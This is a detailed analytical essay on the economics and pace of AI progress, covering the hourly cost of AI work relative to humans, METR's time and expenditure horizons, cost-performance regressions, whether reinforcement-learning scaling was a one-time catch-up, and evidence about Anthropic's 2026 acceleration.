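For each model, Ord found the cheapest of these lines that its curve touches. He calls the point where they touch the sweet spot. Before it, a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and after it by less. He placed the start of the plateau where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a cutoff he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

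| Worker | Point on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | | about $120 |

Multiplying GPT-5's hourly costs by the task lengths gives about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. Spending about 25 times as much lengthened its horizon less than threefold. An o3 attempt at a 1.5-hour task costs $525, and half of those attempts fail, so each completed task costs about $1,050. A human would charge $180 for the same task.

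Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at their cheapest points and at the start of their plateaus. Ord called this moderate evidence that METR's trend was partly due to unsustainable growth in test-time compute. If so, practical uses of AI would fall further and further behind the headline horizons.

Ord acknowledged weaknesses in his data. METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an expensive model, and he suspected that the results were several times too high. If they were three times too high, o3 would cost $117 an hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 would cost $40 on two-hour tasks. Some models also submitted answers only when the budget had almost run out, which makes it hard to see where their progress stopped.

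Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, which is the comparison needed here. One pair of models on his chart does not fit a steady rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, had the same lowest hourly cost as Grok 4, released in 2025.

A more basic problem is that the chart shows spending limits, not what the tasks cost. METR calculates a horizon from tasks of every length, so a success on a four-hour task can raise a horizon that is still below two hours. The limit must be high enough to pay for that success, so dividing it by the shorter horizon makes an hour of work look too expensive. In a 2026 analysis of METR's public data, GPT-5's successful runs on one-to-two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The estimated overstatement ranged from ninefold to 64-fold across the models covered.

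### Longer tasks, or a larger share of human cost?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to Ord's conclusion on other grounds in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026). He argued that models use more compute partly because they complete tasks that would also take a human longer. The cost of using a model may also rise relative to the cost of a human doing the same task, and only this kind of increase brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

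Suppose an old model can do a one-hour task for $4, and two new models can both do four-hour tasks:

| Model | Task length | Cost of the task | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $4 | $4 |
| New model A | 4 hours | $16 | $4 |
| New model B | 4 hours | $160 | $40 |

Both new models' time horizons have doubled twice, and both models cost more per task. Model A's developer could repeat this gain indefinitely without the model becoming more expensive relative to human workers. Repeating it with Model B would make that model less competitive, because its hourly cost would rise another tenfold, to $400.

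Greenblatt expects a model's costs to rise roughly in line with task length at first, as a human's do, but the returns get much worse past some length. On tasks with easily checked answers, for example, he thinks that eight times as much compute might double the horizon. Each doubling would then multiply the hourly cost by four, so a company starting at $4 an hour could buy only about two and a half doublings before reaching $120. With a better model, costs stay roughly in line with length for longer tasks.

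His charts illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they are not evidence about what happened. He suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from models handling longer tasks at a similar fraction of what a human would cost. He thought some of the advances behind AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad were an exception and probably relied on spending much more relative to humans.

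Answering this question requires the cost of each model's runs on tasks near its horizon, the human cost of the same tasks, and the models' release dates, ideally with the same testing software throughout. The analysis that priced GPT-5's runs at $1.29 comes close to meeting these requirements. It estimated costs from the number of tokens in each run and compared them with METR's human costs. Leading models completed tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of the human cost, or roughly $4 an hour, and this share showed no upward trend as horizons grew.

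The same analysis recalculated the horizons, counting a run as a success only if its cost stayed under a cap. Horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months with no cap, and still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with a cap of one thirty-second of the human cost. This test would miss a rise in cost that stayed below the cap, but AI cost remained a steady share of human cost, which suggests there was no such rise.

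These results are much better suited to the question than Ord's chart, but they have their own bias. They mostly cover successful runs, and the long tasks that models succeed on may be the cheap ones. Adding the failed runs raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3 considerably but made little difference to most other models. METR also changed its testing software between models, and its token records did not separate input from output, which companies price differently. Such errors could easily change the 3% figure, but they could hide a steep rise in hourly cost only if they grew with each generation of models.

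Greenblatt's distinction also matters for AISI's comparison of token limits. A limit of 2.5 million tokens per task allows fewer tokens per hour of human work as tasks get longer. Some of the faster growth that AISI found at 50 million tokens may therefore arise because longer tasks contain more work, even if the cost per hour of that work stays the same.

### Exams, where the work stays the same size

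A science question from GPQA Diamond takes an expert as long today as it did in 2024. If running a model on that question now costs ten times as much, the cost per hour of expert work has also risen tenfold.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in the cost of running AI models by combining archived token prices with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, although the price per token generally fell.

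They then estimated how much of the improvement in scores went with higher spending, using two regressions:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · time

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b′ · time + c · log(cost)

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. In the first equation, b is the yearly improvement. In the second, b′ is the yearly improvement among models that cost the same to run, so b − b′ is the part of the yearly improvement associated with rising costs. The table uses models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

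| Benchmark | Yearly improvement | Improvement at equal cost | Share associated with higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

On GPQA Diamond, a model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. So about half of the progress on that benchmark came with higher spending. The share is much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark most like METR's tasks, but that result is based on only 13 data points and is very uncertain.

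The regressions show that cost and performance are associated, but newer models may be more expensive and better for separate reasons. Among the seven models that set a record on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost did not change the estimated yearly improvement. That is weak evidence against the 48% figure, because the effects of cost and release date are hard to separate with only seven models whose costs rose along with their release dates.

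The low share for the mock AIME can be consistent with Ord's earlier estimate that longer reasoning produced 92% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain there. Ord compared models at the same number of tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues compared them at the same cost. When tokens get cheaper, a newer model can reason for much longer without costing more, so progress can depend heavily on extra reasoning and still require little extra money.

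Extra thinking may also raise the cost of exams by a larger factor than the cost of software projects. A model can answer a multiple-choice question in a few words, so a long chain of thought may multiply the cost many times over. A model repairing a program has to read files and run tests however long it thinks. This would help explain why the hourly cost could rise on GPQA Diamond while staying flat on METR's tasks.

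### How long does a high price last?

Even if the first AI system to do a task is too expensive, later ones may soon do it for much less. Epoch AI made this point in reply to Ord in February 2026, estimating very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten a year. As an example, it said the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath fell by a factor of about three between April and December 2025. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI system able to do it, a tenfold yearly decline would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

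Gundlach and colleagues found similar rates. The cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on the mock AIME. They attributed a decline of about threefold a year to better algorithms, after comparing models that anyone can download and run, which face more competition, and allowing for cheaper hardware. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for top-level scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-level scores.

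If Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3 was right, the price of the same work would fall to $120 an hour in about eight months at a fivefold yearly decline, or in under six months at a tenfold decline. At these rates, a single expensive model would delay practical use by less than a year.

A steadily rising hourly cost at the frontier would matter more, because the wait for human-level prices would get longer with each generation. Suppose that leading systems already cost as much per hour as humans, that their hourly cost doubles every year, and that any fixed capability gets five times cheaper each year. Every year of progress would then add about five months to the wait. If the best horizons doubled every four months, the horizons available at a human price would double only about every 5.7 months. Ord feared this divergence, which would slow the practical trend but not stop it.

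The decline in prices could slow. Much of it comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI warns that such models can be brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real use. There is probably also a size below which a model can't work well as a general agent, however it is trained. A chip shortage could also keep prices up.

### METR's expenditure horizon

A single hourly cost hides how the value of AI work changes with the size of the budget. In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed a measure that compares people and AI agents across a whole range of budgets. If s_A(x) is the improvement an agent achieves by spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the improvement a human achieves with the same money, then

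expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

The agent is the better buy at budgets below the crossing point, and the human is at budgets above it. The budget covers wages or tokens and also the cost of experiments, which METR's time horizon leaves out. The measure works only while agents run out of ideas sooner than humans do, because there is no crossing point once agents are ahead at every budget. In a later review of such measures, METR (2026) recommends no single replacement. One option it describes is to divide the human's cost of reaching a given score by the agent's, a ratio that remains meaningful however far ahead agents get.

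METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contributors told METR that six of their improvements, which together saved 9.8%, took about 140 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1% of speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

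Six AI models then worked alone for up to five days, each with a budget of up to $10,000, starting from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. METR retested their solutions many times to remove lucky results. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero.

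The zeros are evidence about whether companies can buy longer horizons. GPT-5 had a budget of thousands of dollars and found no improvements, while models released less than a year later made real improvements on similar budgets. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues found that on other benchmarks, newer models mainly solved harder tasks at a given budget. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% by its expenditure horizon, and the thousands of dollars it spent after that added only about 0.2 percentage points. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so once an agent has used those up, running it again does not double the gain.

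The dollar figures are much less reliable than the contrast between models. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a human could achieve each 1% for $1,000, but $14,400 if each 1% cost $10,000. At $150 an hour, that is 48 minutes to 96 hours of human work. Experiments also made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents had continuous access to 32 high-end chips and probably used them wastefully. METR thinks a cheaper set-up would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress flattened out so sharply.

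Some of the progress was also less useful than it looked. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others as too brittle, such as a trick that stopped updating part of the network just before the network reached the target. All of the progress was small compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of human labour that had gone into the contest.

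### What 2026 models cost

The models in Ord's chart are now outdated, and METR's NanoGPT test has dated quickly too. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the test did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task. A company's claim about its own product on one benchmark is limited evidence, but it is an example of a better model that was also cheaper to use.

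*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gives costs for a wider range of models on long AI research and development tasks run in June and July 2026. Scores are the best of three attempts, and costs are for one attempt.

| Model | Score | Average cost per attempt | Human time that three attempts would buy at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.790 | $89.90 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.772 | $16.50 | 25 minutes |
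| GLM-5.2 | 0.757 | $33.00 | 50 minutes |

The last column shows the break-even point. Opus 4.7 is cheaper than a human if the average task would take a person more than two and a quarter hours. For GPT-5.5, the threshold is 25 minutes. Calculating an hourly cost from these figures would require knowing how long the tasks take people.

The price of the top model can be misleading. Opus 4.7 cost more than five times as much as GPT-5.5 for a score only 0.018 higher. A chart of record-holders alone would show a large jump in cost, even though a much cheaper model performed nearly as well.

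Newer models can cost much more to run on the same work. *AgentTime* (October 2026) tested whether agents can work for a requested length of time, running three of them 666 times each at maximum reasoning effort. At list prices, OpenAI's Sol cost about $4.50 a run, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 about $13.50, and OpenAI's newer Astra about $18. Astra therefore cost four times as much as Sol, which would be a serious rise in hourly cost if both achieved the same results. But the agents were trying to fill a set time, so the figures do not show how cheaply either could have finished the work.

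Spending at OpenAI is another reason for caution. By October 2026, its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day, twice the cost of a person's eight-hour day at METR's rate of $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, $2,400 would buy work that takes a person 600 hours. Either researchers now give their agents an enormous amount of work, much of which may never be used, or real research costs far more per hour than the successful runs on METR's tasks.

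## Was reinforcement learning a one-time catch-up?

From 2024 onwards, AI companies increased the compute they used for RL much faster than they could sustain. This catch-up probably caused a large part of the first speed-up. But doubling times won't necessarily return to seven months once it ends, and the results from 2026 are evidence against a full return.

### The arithmetic of catching up

On the charts OpenAI has published, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds roughly the same number of points to a model's score. Steady progress from RL therefore requires RL compute to keep multiplying. While RL is a tiny part of training, multiplying it adds little to total compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as total compute, and the extra speed should end, though models will keep the gains they have already made.

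If RL takes a share s of training compute, and a company multiplies RL by k without changing pretraining, then

new total ÷ old total = 1 − s + s · k

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, put the growth of total training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company would have to wait this long to afford each increase:

| Increase in RL | Total compute, starting from a 1% share | Wait | Total compute, starting from a 50% share | Wait |
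|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.09 times | 3 weeks | 5.5 times | 15 months |
| 100 times | 1.99 times | 6 months | 50.5 times | 34 months |
| 1,000 times | 11 times | 21 months | 500.5 times | 54 months |

The waits in the last column apply only if the company freezes pretraining the whole time. If it expands both stages together, RL grows only fourfold a year.

RL compute had been growing far faster than that. OpenAI gave o3 ten times as much RL compute as o1 and released it four months later, a pace of 1,000-fold a year. Between the two models, the horizon on TH1 doubled about 1.3 times. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have doubled 0.6 times, which leaves about 0.7 doublings attributable to the extra RL. Raising RL compute from 1% of pretraining compute to an equal amount takes two tenfold increases. By this very rough measure, which rests on one pair of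 models, the whole catch-up would add about 1.4 doublings, or ten months of progress at the old pace.

Epoch AI expected the compute used for RL to reach the limit of total compute within about a year if it kept growing as it had from o1 to o3. Progress might then slow, unless most of it had come from better data and algorithms.

### How large is RL's share?

Companies were still spending little on RL at the start of 2025. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. In June, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on RL as generally small compared with spending on pretraining.

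The largest developers rarely reveal the split for a particular model. The public evidence mostly concerns other companies:

| Date | Model | RL compute relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% |
| By May 2025 | Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% |
| By May 2025 | Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | about equal |
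| February 2026 | Cursor's Composer 1.5 | more than equal, counting all training after pretraining |
| May 2026 | Cursor's Composer 2.5 | up to 5.7 times, counting all training after the original model |

Even the best-documented cases are uncertain. Estimates for the two DeepSeek models differ fivefold, though the models are closely related. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the lower figure, based on chip-hours. Epoch AI reached the higher one by estimating the computation involved. The Nvidia and Microsoft figures are poor guides to the leading models because both companies first trained their models on reasoning written by other AI systems, which reduces the RL those models need.

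Grok 4 is the clearest sign that a leading company had raised its RL compute to the level of its pretraining compute. xAI's launch video showed bars of roughly equal size for the two. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as about tenfold, so Grok 3's RL probably used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. If pretraining compute stayed the same, the tenfold increase in RL multiplied total compute by only 1.8. Another tenfold increase in RL would have multiplied the new total by 5.5.

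Ord thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Some other developers were not close. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, says that pretraining still took most of the chip-hours, although later stages took a significant share.

The coding-tool company Cursor has gone furthest in scaling up RL. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor increased RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model and spent more compute after pretraining than the original developer had spent on pretraining. Scores on Cursor's own coding benchmark kept rising. For a later version, released in May 2026, Cursor put 85% of the compute into further training and RL, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Another 20-fold increase in that part would multiply the total compute by 17. For its next model, Cursor is instead training a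 much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

Cursor's 85% can't be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, because Cursor began with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the 85% includes further pretraining on code. But the sequence fits the catch-up argument, in which a company can expand RL cheaply for a while and then needs a bigger budget.

RL compute could keep growing after it matches pretraining compute, because training the final model is only part of what a developer spends on research. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. If final runs take 10% of the budget and RL is half of that, using ten times as much RL compute would make the final run 5.5 times as large but raise the whole budget by only 45%. Larger RL runs probably need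 larger experiments too, which would add to the cost, but a rich company could afford at least one more large increase after RL had caught up.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) gives the most pessimistic estimate of the gains from further RL. He concluded that RL compute has to grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in test-time compute.

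Ord read this from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against test-time compute. The compute axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100.

| Chart | Rise in accuracy for 100 times more compute | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL compute | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |

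The RL line is about half as steep, so it needs twice as many tenfold increases to cover the same distance. That means four instead of two, or a factor of 10,000 instead of 100. Without rounding, going from 20% to 80% would take 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times more RL.

A later OpenAI chart gives a similar slope. It covers a 1,000-fold increase in RL compute during o1's training and a further tenfold increase for o3. Over that full 10,000-fold range, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The threefold fall in tokens from o1 to o3 also fits Ord's rule, since o3 had ten times as much RL. The similar fall from o3 to GPT-5 doesn't test the rule, because Ord used the rule to infer GPT-5's RL compute.

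RL is inefficient partly because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining, a model gets something to learn from at every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single pass or fail. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

He estimated that RL compute had already grown about a million-fold by late 2025, while total training costs had at most doubled. Another million-fold increase would multiply total costs by about a million. In November he conceded that 10 or 100 times more RL might bring "another jump or two" in reasoning, after which further growth would no longer be cheap.

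Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data were too sparse to support the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had estimated slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axes. He had already partly addressed this objection in his November version, which includes a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, confirming the factor of 100. But the RL curves still come from one company's models and one mathematics competition.

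Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better algorithms can steepen the line. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as a common older one. If OpenAI has doubled its slope since o1, scaling up RL now helps about as much as scaling up test-time compute, and the factor of 10,000 falls to about 100. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL in 2024, when it was a small part of the company's costs. The study shows that slopes can change a lot, but it used much less compute than OpenAI used for o3, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's slope has changed.

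A steeper line, with twice the gain from every tenfold increase in RL, would double RL's contribution both before and after it catches up. That contribution would still fall when RL growth dropped from 1,000-fold a year to fourfold.

### Does RL run into a ceiling?

A straight line on Ord's charts implies that more RL always helps, only at a rising price. Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, found that the line eventually flattens. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours training language models with RL, mainly on mathematics problems, and fitted this curve to the results:

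R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves, R₀ is that share at the start, and C is the RL compute. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For their best method, B was about 2. The model would then make 10% of its possible gain by a third of M of compute, 50% by M, 90% by three times M and 99% by ten times M. Nearly all the improvement comes within a hundredfold range of compute, and RL beyond that adds almost nothing.

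The team also tested the curve's predictions by fitting it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model. They then continued training to 100,000 chip-hours, and the results closely followed the forecast.

But the ceiling could be raised. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A much larger model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to overtake the 8-billion-parameter one. Each ceiling also applies only to one model trained on one set of problems. A company that buys new training tasks, starts from a better model or allows longer reasoning gets a new curve with more room to improve.

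Short runs can't show where a ceiling is. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that most of their RL runs ended before the curve flattened, so they used a straight line instead:

R = f(L) + g · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the model's pretraining error, C is the RL compute, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. Lower L raises f, the score at C₀. The slope g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C, and it grows with the amount of pretraining data.

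They tested this on chess, where a program can check every move and small models already play reasonably well. The models, which had 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned from human games and then practised puzzles with RL. With more pretraining, a model performed better after the same amount of RL and gained more from further RL. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor observed something similar in a commercial product, where reducing the pretraining error improved the results of later RL.

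A company whose RL has caught up can therefore improve its returns by expanding pretraining again, but it is less clear how it should divide the money. In the chess study, the best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20% to 28% across the model sizes tested, but *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share rises at first and then falls. Both give pretraining the largest share. If 28% were right for leading models, a company starting at 1% could usefully expand RL only about 40-fold at a fixed level of pretraining, and Grok 4's RL share would already be too high. Neither study is close enough to the scale of a leading model to settle what the best share is.

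RL doesn't behave the same way in every environment. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained game-playing agents that were not language models. In both games they studied, skill rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, and small runs predicted the results of runs up to 100 times larger. In one of the games, the best model size shrank as compute grew over part of the range. They argue against expecting such laws to hold in every RL environment, which is a reason to be cautious about extending a trend from AIME problems to week-long software projects.

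### The forecast of a return to seven months

Soon after METR's January 2026 update, one LessWrong writer's best guess was that growth would begin to slow in 2026, as RL became a sizeable part of compute spending, and that doubling times would return to seven months by around the end of the year.

Even so, the gain would have been large. Doubling every 3.5 months for two years gives 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old pace. The extra 3.4 doublings would make horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, equivalent to two extra years of ordinary progress. The companies would have gained those years without increasing their total compute any faster than before.

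A commenter who made the catch-up argument in 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, thought RL would move the old trend forward by less than a year. One reason for the disagreement is the starting point. Counting from GPT-4o makes the later progress look more exceptional, because part of it made up for the slow 14 months after GPT-4. The table shows how far ahead of a seven-month trend later models were on TH1.1:

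| Trend starts from | Lead of GPT-5, August 2025 | Lead of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 months | 19 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 23 months | 29 months |

The commenter's estimate was reasonable when it was made, since on the older TH1 figures GPT-5 was only four or five months ahead of a trend starting from GPT-4. The estimate also agrees with the ten months that the o1-to-o3 comparison gives for a catch-up from a 1% share. But by February 2026 the lead was more than a year, whichever starting point is used for the trend. Even with METR's correction for noise in the task lengths, the lead over a trend from GPT-4 is about 14 months.

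RL could account for the larger gain if it started from much less than 1%. At 0.7 of a doubling per tenfold increase in RL compute, 3.4 extra doublings would take nearly five tenfold increases. Ord estimates a million-fold increase, which is six tenfold increases, but his figure includes RL's early growth before o1. If RL did not start that low, something besides RL compute must have contributed.

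### Did growth slow in 2026?

The longest public horizon was about six hours in December 2025. The first three rows of this table project it forward at different speeds, and the last gives METR's results:

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doublings from the start | 10 hours | 18 hours |
| Growth slows evenly over the year to seven-month doublings | 15 hours | 32 hours |
| 3.5-month doublings throughout | 16 hours | 53 hours |
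| METR's measurement | roughly 16 hours (TH1.1) | up to 27 hours (TH2) |

The May result makes an immediate return to the old pace unlikely, though METR's estimates are imprecise for horizons that long. It can't distinguish a gradual slowdown from no slowdown, because both would have produced nearly the same horizon by then. The November result of 27 hours should have been more informative, but METR had changed its tasks. Taken at face value, it suggests that growth slowed considerably. But if the harder TH2 tasks halve a model's measured horizon, 27 hours is equivalent to 54 hours on the old scale, which matches uninterrupted fast growth. METR's 3.6-month average doesn't show which is right.

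OpenAI's internal records are better suited to the question because they allow a comparison between March and October 2026. They imply a doubling time of three and a half to five months at 50% success, which is evidence against a full return to seven months by October, although changes in the mix of tasks could have distorted the estimate. A partial slowdown remains possible, especially at 80% success.

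### What is left of the catch-up argument

OpenAI's figures support the claim that RL drove much of the first speed-up, and continued fast progress doesn't refute it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, reports how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8.

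Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion in *RL Environments and RL for Science* in January 2026, reporting that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o.

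OpenAI's chart may understate the progress in pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it divides text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected chart would hide some improvement. Ord also suspects that the chart's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. And "after pretraining" includes better training tasks, better algorithms and the longer reasoning that RL makes possible, as well as RL compute.

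The prediction of seven-month doublings is less well supported because it assumes that nothing else speeds up as RL slows down. At OpenAI, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The company attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If better pretraining also makes RL more productive, as the chess study found, it could have offset the slower growth of RL and kept progress fast after the catch-up ended.

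The prediction would also be slightly too pessimistic if pretraining had kept to its old pace, because RL keeps contributing after it catches up. At fourfold growth a year, RL compute grows tenfold in 20 months, which adds about 0.7 of a doubling by the earlier estimate. The old trend adds 2.9 doublings in the same period, for a total of 3.6, or one about every five and a half months.

The catch-up may also not have been over in 2026. The largest companies have not shown when their RL reached the scale of pretraining, and they could have scaled it further by diverting compute from experiments. Later training kept producing gains. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 improved on Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 without a new pretraining run. If those gains required another tenfold increase in RL compute, the slowdown may only have been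 postponed. If they came from better tasks and methods with similar compute, the limit on RL compute matters much less than Ord feared.

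## What has kept progress fast since late 2025?

Progress at Anthropic has probably stayed fast because of a much larger model in spring 2026 and then the growing use of AI in the research itself. METR studied the company's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Training compute also kept growing, but no faster than before, so it helps explain why progress continued but not why it sped up. There is much less evidence about other companies.

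### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. It scored the model on its own index, the AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Up to Opus 4.6, the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen along a nearly straight line, by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored only 1.0 point above it, within the usual error.

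Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a chosen model, then dividing the second slope by the first. The ratio for Mythos Preview depended heavily on where the lines met. It was 1.9 if they met at Opus 4.5, with growth rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and 4.3 if they met at Opus 4.6, with growth rising from 15.7 to 67.4. The higher ratio comes almost entirely from two models released two months apart, so it measures the size of a jump and can't show that growth would continue at the new rate.

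The jump was smaller on METR's tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd expected an 80% time horizon of about six hours, which would have been six months of progress in two months. The measured horizon was four hours. If horizons double every four months, the shortfall was a little over two months of progress, so the gain was still nearly twice the normal pace.

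One explanation is that models have grown larger. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous top model, and Todd takes this as a sign that it was about five times larger. An unusually large training run produces gains earlier than they would otherwise have come, but a company can't keep enlarging its runs at that rate.

Anthropic offered a research advance as another explanation. In a passage that Zvi quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic reports that it interviewed the people involved and concluded that humans had made the advance without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive.

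Both explanations may be right, since the advance may have made so large a model worth training. That is roughly Zvi's reading. It also fits the result for Opus 4.7, because a general improvement in training methods should have lifted the smaller model too, unless it came too late for that model's training. But we can't tell from Opus 4.7 whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research, because the two models came out so close together that researchers had little time to use Mythos Preview in building Opus 4.7.

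Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Naam converted the Mythos Preview score to Epoch AI's public scale and found that Claude models had moved from well below OpenAI's to slightly above them, with no acceleration in the industry as a whole. Greenblatt doubts that the conversion is meaningful. Zvi accepts it but thinks Claude models should be compared with earlier ones, which presumably had the same weaknesses on these tests.

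Under any of these explanations, AI-assisted research did not cause the jump. If nothing else had changed, later models would have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether that had happened. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. The full report was about 100 pages long, and a redacted version came out on 5 November.

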